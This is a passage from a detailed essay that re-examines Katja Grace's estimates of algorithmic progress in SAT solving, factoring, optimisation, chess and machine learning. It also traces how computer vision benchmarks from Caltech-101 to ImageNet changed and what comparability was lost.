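This method underestimates progress when solving times depend partly on luck. Suppose solvers have not improved, and a problem takes them either 50 or 200 seconds with equal probability. The four equally likely ratios of later time to earlier time are 1, 4, 0.25 and 1. Their average is 1.56, which looks like a 56% slowdown. The average is too high because a lucky first run can make the ratio very large, while an unlucky one can only bring it closer to zero. Grace recognised this bias and wrote that her figures were underestimates. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root, would have given exactly 1.

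The table below gives her results for all three kinds of problem. The middle columns show the mean ratio of later to earlier time over two years.

| Problems | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods | Reduction in time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 19% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 29% |

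The annual figure for industrial and handcrafted problems comes from the square root of 0.65, about 0.81. The ratios behind the average were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, though a few problems took two to ten times as long as before. About 6% of problems changed by less than 1%.

Progress was much faster from 2009 to 2011 than in the previous two years. In 2011 the organisers switched to computers with a slightly lower clock speed but 16 times as much memory. Grace thought the new machines could not explain the whole difference. More entrants may also have helped, since she used the best time from any solver, and the best of 70 solvers will tend to beat the best of 50 even if the typical solver is no better. Järvisalo and colleagues counted 78 solvers submitted to the main track in 2011.

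### Hard problems and reused problems

Solving time fell by 9% per year for problems that had first taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken between 1 and 100 seconds, and 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Grace was interested in this pattern because it bears on whether progress speeds up. If solvers improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones, progress on any given problem should slow down as they get better at it.

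Some of the pattern would appear even if solvers improved at the same rate on easy and hard problems. A problem can end up in the slowest group because solvers were unlucky with it, and they will probably have better luck next time. The time limit has a similar effect. If solvers become twice as slow on a problem that took almost all the allowed time, none of them finishes it, and Grace left unfinished problems out of her averages. That also excluded problems that nobody could solve in one contest but somebody solved in the next, which may have been the biggest improvements.

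She worried that organisers might keep a problem because they expected it to stay in a certain range of difficulty. *The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) confirms that they did choose problems by difficulty. The organisers ran three recent leading solvers on the candidate application problems (their new name for the industrial category). They called a problem easy if all three solved it within 30 seconds and hard if none solved it within the time limit. The judges wanted 10% easy problems, 40% medium and 50% hard. Of the 127 older problems in the final selection, 63 were hard. Choosing problems on which the 2007 solvers had done badly probably makes later progress look faster, which offsets some of the downward bias in the averages.

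The same selection affects attempts to measure progress by entering old winners in a new contest. In the first phase of the 2009 contest, the new solver precosat solved 164 of the 292 application problems, and the 2007 version of Rsat solved 133. Both ran on the same computers, so hardware cannot explain the gap. But Rsat was one of the three solvers that the organisers had used to define "hard", so it had already failed to solve about half of the problems in the set. On handcrafted problems, the winner solved 131 and the 2007 version of MiniSat solved 119.

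Later contests relied less on old problems. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, report that at least 75% of the problems in recent contests were new. This makes it harder to tune solvers to the problems in advance, but it also leaves fewer repeated problems for comparisons like Grace's.

### Random problems

Organisers generate new random problems for each contest, using the same settings for the number of variables and clauses. Grace therefore had to compare groups of similar problems instead of individual ones, and only 25 groups had usable results from more than one contest.

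Grace used the 25th and 75th percentile times rather than the median, which jumped around. About half of the problems in each group were satisfiable and half were not, and the two kinds take very different amounts of time. Suppose satisfiable problems take 1 second and unsatisfiable ones take 100. In a group of 21 problems, the median is 1 second if 11 are satisfiable and 100 seconds if only 10 are. The 25th and 75th percentiles are steadier because they usually fall well inside one kind or the other.

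At the 25th percentile, groups of problems that had first taken less than a second slowed by about 25% a year, and the slowest groups improved most. The study's table gives an annual reduction of 76% for those slowest groups, but the ratio of 0.12 printed beside it implies 65%. At the 75th percentile, harder problems did not show more improvement. The slowest groups improved by 25% a year and the intermediate groups by 47%, though there were only four intermediate groups.

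Grace used the random problems to check for tuning, since nobody can tune an algorithm to problems that don't exist yet. She wrote that performance had improved more on these than on the industrial and handcrafted problems, which suggested that tuning had little effect. Her tables show greater improvement only at the 75th percentile, where the reduction was 29% a year for random problems, compared with 19% for the others. At the 25th percentile, the reduction for random problems was 12% a year. The comparison therefore does not rule out that tuning had some effect.

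### Two different headline figures

Grace put the improvement of SAT solvers at 5–15% a year in her summary and around 10% in her conclusion, but her tables give 12–29%. She did not explain the difference, which matters because she had linked an intelligence explosion to doubling times of between six months and five years. If solving time falls by 5–15% a year, it halves every 4 to 14 years, which is mostly outside that range. At 12–29% a year, it halves every 2 to 5½ years, which is mostly within it.

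MIRI repeated the lower figure when it announced the study, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated it too. The figures in the study's tables are preferable, because readers can see how Grace calculated them.

### Hand-picked SAT problems

The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had collected solving times for problems that illustrated how fast the field was moving. One circuit problem, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Solving it became about 180,000 times faster in seven years, or more than five times faster each year on average. If solving times had fallen by 19% a year, as they did in the contests, solvers would have become about four times faster over the same period.

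Grace could not tell what hardware he had used. In a later comparison by Marques-Silva, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds on the same problem instead of 1,805, so the size of the speed-up depends a good deal on which solver and machine represent 1994. Even on the problems he selected, progress was uneven. No solver in either comparison could finish a problem called c6288, and on several others a 2008 solver was slower than one from 2003.

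Most of the largest gains came early, often when a solver that finished in seconds replaced one that had run out of time. A collection of successes will contain many such cases, because problems that were always easy or are still unsolved would not show progress. By 2019 Marques-Silva himself was much less enthusiastic about recent progress. Biere and colleagues name him as a proponent of the claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades, a claim they reject.

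### Factoring

The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2013, or about 5.5 digits a year. Grace gives this as the rate for the previous two decades in her summary, but gaining 200 digits at that rate takes about 36 years, so the figure is an average over a longer period.

The records are reliable but much less useful as a measure of algorithms, because the contests had no limit on computing time. The processor time used to set a record grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Grace had to make a rough conversion to get that figure, because her source changed its unit of computing in 2000.

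Ten-thousand-fold growth in two decades is a doubling every 18 months, roughly as fast as computers were improving. She therefore suggested that the records measure what people could factor in a fixed amount of calendar time with the computers of the day. The records combine the effects of better methods and faster machines, and she did not try to separate them. Doing so would require knowing how many digits the methods of different years could handle with the same amount of computation.

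### Mixed integer programming

Mixed integer programming (MIP) means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints, where some quantities must be whole numbers. For example, an airline planning a route can use 7.5 tonnes of fuel but cannot assign 2.5 aircraft.

The best evidence for this field came from Robert Bixby, who co-wrote the solver Gurobi. Most versions of an older solver, CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007 were run on 1,852 real-world problems, apparently all on the same hardware. The problems came from a library of 2,791, after duplicates, many problems that seemed too easy and a few that seemed too hard were removed. Grace concluded that the solver had roughly doubled in speed every year, though some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

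Doubling every year for 16 years would make a solver about 65,000 times faster. But according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), the researcher Lodi made another comparison of the same two versions, from 1991 and 2007, and found a geometric mean speed-up of only 67.9 on 1,734 problems, or about 30% a year.

Time limits probably explain part of this gap. On the full set of 1,852 problems, the 1991 version solved 15.0% within 30,000 seconds and the 2007 version solved 67.1%. The 1991 version therefore has no solving time for most of the problems, and using the time limit in its place understates the speed-up. Comparing each version with the next avoids some of the missing times, but it requires multiplying a long chain of estimates, as with Elo ratings. The doubling is best treated as one estimate at the high end, while the increase from 15.0% to 67.1%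 is solid evidence of a large improvement.

Grace also cites Martin Grötschel's claim that the speed of solving one production-planning problem roughly doubled each year from 1988 to 2003. She thought he had very likely chosen the problem for its large speed-up. Slides from Gurobi (2015) seem to show the same example, with every version of CPLEX run on one computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. This was a fair test of the software, but it covered only one problem.

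The data on employee scheduling were much messier. The University of Nottingham kept results for 16 algorithms on 48 scheduling problems, but most combinations were missing, the hardware varied, and some programmers cared more about covering many kinds of problem than about getting the best score. Many of the flat lines on Grace's chart had only two data points, with the later result worse than the earlier one, so they are weak evidence that progress had stopped.

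### Physics simulation

The physics evidence came mainly from a chart in a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*. It showed the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations improving about as much from software as from hardware. The chart came with little explanation, and the people who compiled it were arguing for more support for such simulations, so Grace assumed they had picked examples with rapid progress.

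In a more extreme example from the same report, faster computers made simulations of spin systems (simple models of magnets) about a thousand times faster from 1970 to 1995, and better algorithms made them a further ten million times faster. This doesn't fit her general finding that algorithms contributed at most as much as hardware. Her physics examples came from advocates, so they show what is possible in a favourable case but can't be used to estimate the typical rate.

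### Machine learning

Here Grace found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, but she had no long series of results from the same test. For parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), she listed accuracies of 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The textbook that supplied the later figures warned that they were not directly comparable and that researchers might be fitting their programs too closely to a few collections of text. Taken at face value, the figures show the error rate falling by about a third between 1992 and 2008, which is slow progress whether measured by percentage accuracy or by the share of errors removed.

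In speech recognition, error rates fell by about the same number of points each time training data grew by a fixed factor. The speech researcher Roger Moore extended this trend and estimated that programs would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to transcribe broadcast news without errors. The upper figure is more than a thousand years of continuous speech. His estimate assumed that methods would stay the same and that all gains would come from more data.

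The computer scientist Ernest Davis said that in language processing, a nearly trivial method often gets a fairly good score, moderate effort improves it noticeably, and each further point is hard to gain. He cited a 1979 program that extracted about 40% of the facts from certain news stories and programs that scored in the mid-60s some 35 years later, but cautioned that the two numbers were not comparable. Grace presented his remarks as an expert's impressions, and noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. In 2017, AI Impacts added that machine learning had progressed faster since her study, and repeated her overall estimate of algorithmic progress only "with low confidence".

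### Why these six fields?

Readers asked about the choice of fields when the study came out. One said SAT solving and factoring were general problems of wide interest, whereas chess and Go mostly showed what happens when people put a lot of work into something narrow. Another thought the choice depended largely on where data were easiest to get.

An average over fields would look quite different depending on which further fields were added. One reader proposed web browsers, where programs for running JavaScript had become more than 100 times faster on the same hardware in about ten years. Others discussed data compression, where progress in shrinking files must eventually slow because information theory limits how small a file can get.

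A later critic objected that all such fields might be poor guides to AI in general. In SAT solving or scheduling, many specialists refine solutions to a well-defined problem, while progress towards general intelligence might depend more on finding a new way to frame the problem. This is a reasonable objection to using the study's rates in a forecast, but they are still as useful as a history of those fields.

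Grace thought it might be better to get more reliable data on the existing fields before adding new ones. She had used data from three SAT contests, but the organisers had data from seven. She also suggested collecting old programs and running them on modern computers, which would show directly how much of the improvement came from software.

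## How much of the progress came from better algorithms rather than faster computers?

Grace found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of all progress. For games, she estimated how much of the total improvement faster computers alone would have produced and credited algorithms with the rest.

Estimates of hardware's share of the progress in chess were rough. Leading programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware's share depends on how many points each doubling adds, and Grace found several values for this. Chess forums put it at 60. From SSDF's 120-point jump in 2008, she estimated 0 to 30, after allowing for the extra processor cores and the 64-bit system. The 1970s experiments with Belle imply 77. Hardware accounts for 20 of the 50 points a year if a doubling adds 30 points, 40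 if it adds 60, and all 50 if it adds 77. Grace called these estimates "very noisy" and thought them consistent with hardware having produced about half of the progress. In Go, a doubling added roughly 100 points, and less for stronger programs, which again suggested about half.

### What subtraction gets wrong

Subtraction assumes that a faster computer helps old and new programs equally. Suppose that a program's performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power *C* it uses:

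performance = *k* log *C* + *b*

An algorithm that raises *b* helps by the same amount on every computer, while one that raises *k* helps more on faster computers. If *k* grows by Δ*k* over twenty years while log *C* grows by Δ(log *C*), the new program gains more from the new hardware than the old program does, by Δ*k* × Δ(log *C*). This extra gain requires both the new algorithm and the new computer. But subtracting the hardware estimate from total progress credits all of it to algorithms if the estimate comes from old programs, and to hardware if it comes from new ones.

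A better design is to run old and new programs on old and new computers and compare all four combinations. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this with 200 satisfiability problems. It compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one had a Xeon processor that ran at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average share of problems that the three solvers in each group solved.

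| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The share rose by 69.2 percentage points in total. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 13.7 points and the new solvers then add 55.5, so algorithms seem to account for 80% of the progress. If the new solvers are installed first, they add 20.5 points and the new computer then adds 48.7, which puts algorithms at 30%. The two estimates of the algorithms' contribution differ by 35 points, or half of the total improvement, entirely because of the interaction between the solvers and the computer.

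Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, because new solvers on the old computer (46.8%) did slightly better than old solvers on the new one (40.0%). I'd be wary of such a small lead, because both combinations solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers could finish.

Some of the interaction between algorithms and hardware comes from techniques that need a fast machine. Fichte and colleagues also ran several solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with and without a preprocessor, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. Adding the preprocessor reduced the number of problems Knuth's most basic solver could solve from six to four on the old computer, but increased it from four to 45 on the new one. Tuning may matter too. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 contest, solved the most problems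 on the new computer (195) but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106.

The experiment probably understates the interaction between new software and new hardware. Fichte and colleagues left out many recent contest problems because they were too large for the old computer, and these are the problems most likely to need both. They also limited every solver to 512 MB of memory, although the new computer had 128 GB.

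### Optimisation solvers from 2001 to 2020

For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Thorsten Koch and three colleagues could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new computers, because the newest solvers do not run on old computers. They ran old and new solvers on a modern desktop, and measured the effect of hardware separately by running old solvers on both that desktop and an 870 MHz Pentium III. The desktop was about 20 times as fast, though the speedup ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times across 33 test problems.

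On problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day, better algorithms made solvers about 50 times as fast for mixed integer programs and about nine times as fast for linear programs, in which every quantity may be a fraction. Koch and colleagues multiplied these factors by 20, the speed-up from hardware, to get total speed-ups of 1,000 and 180. In doublings, hardware contributed 4.3, and algorithms contributed 5.6 for mixed integer programs and 3.2 for linear ones. Algorithms therefore contributed about 130% as much as hardware for mixed integer programs and 75% as much for linear ones, so only linear programming falls within Grace's range. But multiplying the two factors assumes that hardware speeds up old and new solvers equally, and nobody can check this without timings for the fourth combination of old or new solver and old or new hardware.

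The factor of 50 also leaves out the biggest improvement, which was on problems the old solvers could not finish. Of 240 problems in a 2017 collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern computer, while the new solvers typically took 104 seconds. If the time limit is used in place of the missing solving times, the average speed-up depends on the limit. It is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. With a heavy penalty for unfinished problems, it reaches 8,125. Koch and colleagues sensibly reported the solved and unsolved problems separately.

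The gains from better hardware and better algorithms can also overlap. A mixed integer solver repeatedly splits a problem into cases, called branches. Recent computers have more processor cores, which let a solver examine more branches at once, but most new algorithms are designed to avoid branching altogether. Of 339 problems, the old solvers finished two without branching and the new ones finished 25. Extra cores are of little use on such problems, so the combined gain there can be smaller than the separate gains from hardware and algorithms would suggest.

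### Old chess programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a similar experiment in chess, to separate general improvements from adaptation to faster machines. One match would show how little computing a new program needed to equal an old one on old hardware, and another would show how much extra computing the old program needed to equal the new one on new hardware.

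Michael Hippke had already tried part of this. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he estimated that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 486 processor, a chip already on sale in 1994. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's computing and played each version against the next. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 14 Elo points. The last, from 8,500 positions, lowered it by 335. Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate rating gaps, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. The gain from doubling computing therefore depends on the starting amount, so Grace's method has no single value to subtract for each doubling.

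Hippke next compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a good processor had become about eight times as fast in that period, and the extra speed gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. CCRL rated the two programs 379 points apart, so he attributed half of the progress to hardware. (The Stockfish team's own tests showed a gap of 631 points, which gave him a share of 30%.) This calculation is flawed because CCRL gives programs equal computing power, so the 379 points already exclude gains from hardware. Total progress was closer to 189 + 379 = 568 points, and hardware's share was about a third.

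He later rented a server and played Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3,630, so Rebel's was 2,689 on the modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On these figures, hardware about 200 times as fast added 274 of the 1,215 points gained, or 23%. Before the experiments, he had expected hardware to account for about 70%.

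The 23% share for hardware relies on two different rating lists, since Rebel's old rating came from SSDF in 1996 and Stockfish's came from CCRL. SSDF cut its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and applying that cut to Rebel raises hardware's share to 28%. For hardware's share to reach half, Rebel's old rating would have to be nearly 700 points too high. An error that large is hard to believe, so algorithms probably contributed more than half of the gain along this route, in which the hardware improves first.

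Measuring progress by computing power saved can reverse the answer. One participant in the discussion compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Hardware mattered more for reaching Fritz's level, since modern software could have matched it with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware had cut the cost of that computing by far more than a thousandfold. Software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not get there on any realistic computer.

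### When computing power and algorithms improve together

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed much more of the progress to hardware. They found that computing power explained 49 to 94% of the variation in performance among systems in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, the figure was 88%, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which at that rate corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually.

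Algorithms improved over the same years as computers. If both improve steadily, ratings will follow computing power closely even if better algorithms cause much of the gain. Thompson and colleagues interpret the relationship as causal, but Rebel's result is a reason for caution. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a machine 200 times as fast should have raised Rebel's rating by about 560 points, but the rating rose by 274, or 374 after the SSDF correction. Diminishing returns may explain some of the shortfall. The rest is probably because the regression's estimate for hardware includes some software progress, so 88% looks too high as an estimate of hardware's contribution to progress in chess.

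### The cost of matching AlexNet

Machine learning researchers can measure algorithmic progress separately from hardware speed by counting arithmetic operations. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team set its ImageNet record in 2012, as their target. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

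This is a clean measure of algorithmic progress, but the exact factor depends on details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a factor of 30. They also changed how quickly the later networks adjusted during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Because the target stays at the 2012 level, the test doesn't measure how much the same inventions help a much larger network.

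### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible by training small models with and without various changes. Together, these changes made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

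Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to the amount of computing that a typical notable model used in 2023, the trends imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and the amount of training text.

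That total is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is firmer evidence, and it is what one would expect if the transformer raised *k* as well as *b*.

The rate of algorithmic progress depends on which models are used for comparison, even when measuring a single series of models. Gundlach and colleagues consider ever-larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

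Economists' models of AI research often rest on the same assumption as Grace's subtraction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the usual method is to credit algorithms with any improvement that extra training computation does not explain, and rejects this method because progress has been greater at large scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by assuming that only *b* changes, but notes that if *k* changes too, better algorithms may add much more at large computing budgets than at small ones.

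The consequences for Grace's estimates are clearest in mixed integer programming. Her main series compared solver versions going back to 1991 on modern hardware, so it credited algorithms with any gains that also required the faster machine. But she wanted to forecast how far software could improve if hardware stayed the same. Someone asking this about satisfiability solvers in 1999 would have wanted the gain on the 1999 computer, which was 20.5 points, rather than the 55.5 points that the same solvers gained on the 2019 machine. Even 20.5 is probably too low, because hardly anyone was writing solvers for a Pentium III during those twenty years. Grace's range of 50 to 100% is still a reasonable rough description of the past, but forecasters should not treat it as a constant.

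## How did computer vision change its benchmarks, and what was lost each time?

Hernandez and Brown could use AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target because the ImageNet contest stopped changing its categories and test photographs in 2012. Computer vision has rarely had such a stable test. Within about ten years, researchers moved from Caltech-101 to PASCAL VOC, ImageNet and COCO. Each new benchmark used new photographs, and usually a new task and scoring rule.

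| Benchmark | Years | Categories and photographs | Task | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Collected 2003 | 101 categories, most with about 50 photographs | Name the object | 67.6% correct (2007) |
| Caltech-256 | 2007 | 256 categories, 30,607 photographs | Name the object | 34.1% correct (2007) |
| PASCAL VOC | 2005–2012 | 4 categories, later 20; 11,540 photographs for training and validation in 2012 | Say which kinds of object are present; draw a box round each object | Average precision of 82.2% for presence and 40.9% for boxes (2012) |
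| ImageNet contest | 2010–2017 | 1,000 categories, about 1.4 million photographs | Name the labelled object within five guesses | Error of 28.2% (2010) and 2.25% (2017) |
| COCO | From 2014 | 80 outlined categories, 328,000 photographs | Box and outline every object | Average precision of 19.1% for boxes, using an older method (2014) |

The results in the last column don't form a series because some are shares of correct answers, some are shares of mistakes, and average precision is neither.

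### From 101 categories to 256

The makers of Caltech-101 chose its categories, downloaded examples from Google Images and removed those that didn't fit, according to Hugging Face's *Caltech 256*. *Caltech 101* (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022) dates the collection to September 2003. A program had to assign each photograph to one of the 101 categories, and its score was the share it got right. Researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 photographs per category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

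The photographs in Caltech 101 were too uniform. Most showed one object in the middle, often facing the same way, and some had artifacts from image rotation that a program could learn to recognise. Griffin, Holub and Perona's *Caltech 256* more than doubled the number of categories, avoided the artifacts and raised the minimum number of photographs per category from 31 to 80. Four sorters looked at 92,652 images and kept about a third, according to the researchers' notes reproduced in Academic Torrents' *Caltech256 Image Dataset*.

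Griffin's team tested a method on both collections. It scored 67.6% on Caltech-101 and 34.1% on Caltech-256, according to CVSSP, a vision research centre at the University of Surrey. A chart of the best scores that switched collections in 2007 would therefore show accuracy falling by about half, although no method had got worse. Doubling every Caltech-256 score would correct the chart for this method, but another method's score might have fallen by a third or two thirds. It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the extra categories and how much from harder photographs. Caltech-256 included some images from 29 of the largest Caltech-101 categories, and separate scores on those would have helped to answer this.

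Even the Caltech-101 record is unreliable on its own. CVSSP lists 80% for the original 2004 paper, which would make the 2007 result a decline. *Table of results for Caltech 101 dataset*, a list reposted on a blog, puts two methods from 2009 at about 73%. The 80% is probably a mistake or a score on an easier task, so a trend line shouldn't start from it.

### Average precision

A European research network funded the PASCAL VOC contest. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues date its first round to 2005, a year later than Grace did. The photographs came mostly from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and often showed several objects. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes the contest as a reaction to the lax training and testing standards of earlier collections.

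The two main tasks were classification ("is there a car in this photograph?") and detection ("where are the cars?"). For detection, a program draws boxes and gives each one a confidence level. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. For example, if a 10-by-10-pixel box is the right size but three pixels too far to the left, the shared area is 70 and the total area is 130, so the overlap is 54% and the box is correct. At four pixels, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%, and the box is wrong. Extra boxes around the same object also count as wrong.

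*Average precision* scores the whole ranked list of boxes, and it is highest when a program finds every object and is most confident in its correct boxes. Suppose the test photographs contain three cars, and a program's five boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of boxes that are correct so far is 1/1 at the first car, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, which averages 75.6%. A missed car contributes zero, so without the last box the score would be 55.6%.

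Until 2009 the organisers used a cruder version, which took the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 100% of objects found. The same five boxes would have scored 76.4% under that rule. The difference is small here, but larger than some of the gaps between contestants.

Average precision also depends on how common an object is. A program that ranks photographs at random will have an average precision roughly equal to the share that contain the object. In the 2012 training and validation data, people appeared in 35% of photographs and sheep in 3%, so that year's winning classification scores, 95.0% for people and 79.2% for sheep, had very different baselines. A new dataset with a different mix of objects would change the scores even if programs recognised each kind of object just as well as before.

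### Old photographs in new PASCAL tests

Up to 2008, the organisers of PASCAL VOC released entirely new photographs each year. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, reports that the number of categories also rose from four to ten to 20. Scores from those years therefore can't be compared with one another.

*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes how the organisers changed the contest in 2009. From then on they kept the old photographs and added new ones, and never moved a photograph between the training, validation and test sets. Everyone who entered in 2010, 2011 or 2012 therefore also submitted answers for the 2009 test photographs. The organisers had all these answers on their server and could rescore them on the 2009 photographs alone, which also corrected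 for a change in how they calculated average precision.

This is the best overlap in any of the vision benchmarks. On the shared photographs, the best classification score rose between 2009 and 2012 for all 20 categories, though not in every year. The upward trend was weaker for detection. The gains are not purely due to better methods, because the training and validation data grew from 7,054 photographs to 11,540 over the same period. Removing that effect would have required training the 2012 programs on the 2009 data.

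The organisers also withheld the test answers from 2008, after seeing some evidence that researchers had used the 2007 test set to choose their settings. Even so, small differences between entries meant little. Torralba and Efros cite a statistical test by the organisers that found no significant difference between the top eight methods of 2010.

PASCAL VOC closed after 2012, the year its leading organiser, Mark Everingham, died. It was still far from saturated. The winning entries averaged 82.2% for classification and only 40.9% for detection across the 20 categories. Its main weakness was its small size. Researchers wanted to train larger systems on more categories, and ImageNet already offered 50 times as many.

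### A thousand categories and five guesses

The ImageNet contest started in 2010 with 1.46 million photographs. Labelling every object in them would have cost too much, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, confirmed just one label per photograph. As a result, a program could be marked wrong for naming an object that was in the picture, such as an apple next to a strawberry when the label was "strawberry".

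The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label, and the *top-1 error* counts only the first guess. If a program ranks the correct labels of five photographs first, third, first, seventh and second, its top-5 error is 20% and its top-1 error is 60%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contestants ranked in the same order on both measures, and from 2012 the contest used only the top-5 error. The choice matters more for a historical record, because top-5 scores reach their limit much sooner. By 2018 the best model had a top-5 error of about 4% but a top-1 error of 17%.

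| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | First contest |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 321 categories replaced |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 90 categories replaced with dog breeds |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | None |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | None |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | None |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | None |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | None |

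These results are for systems trained only on the contest's data. The Toronto team's 2012 system had an error of 15.3% when it was also trained on extra photographs, so two correct charts can show different figures for the best-known result in the series.

Russakovsky and colleagues treat all the years as comparable because the scale of the test stayed the same. That argument is weak for 2010 to 2012, when hundreds of categories changed and no common system linked the rounds. Between 2011 and 2012, the Xerox team's error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, perhaps because dog breeds are hard to tell apart, but the University of Amsterdam's fell from 31.0% to 29.6%. Both changes are small compared with the drop to 16.4%. From 2012 the comparison is sound, and the error fell by a factor of seven in five years on the same test.

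In ImageNet's detection contest, the winning average precision nearly doubled, from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The organisers had added training data in between, so Russakovsky and colleagues looked for systems that had been trained both with and without it. The Amsterdam team's 2013 system improved from 22.6% to 26.3% with the new data, and the team's 2014 method reached 32.0% on the same data. The extra photographs therefore added 3.7 points, and the better method added 5.7. A system based on neural networks gained a similar 3.1 points from the new data. Most of the jump in the winning score probably came from better methods.

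By 2017 the classification contest had little left to measure. The organisers announced that year's round would be the last and devoted its workshop to open problems. The 100,000 test photographs were still enough to distinguish an error rate of 2.25% from one of 2.99%, but both were well below the roughly 5% error rate of a trained person. Russakovsky and colleagues had also checked 1,500 test photographs and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%, which could account for up to about a seventh of the last winner's errors. After the contest closed, Stanford's AI Index extended the series with published results.

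### From naming objects to outlining them

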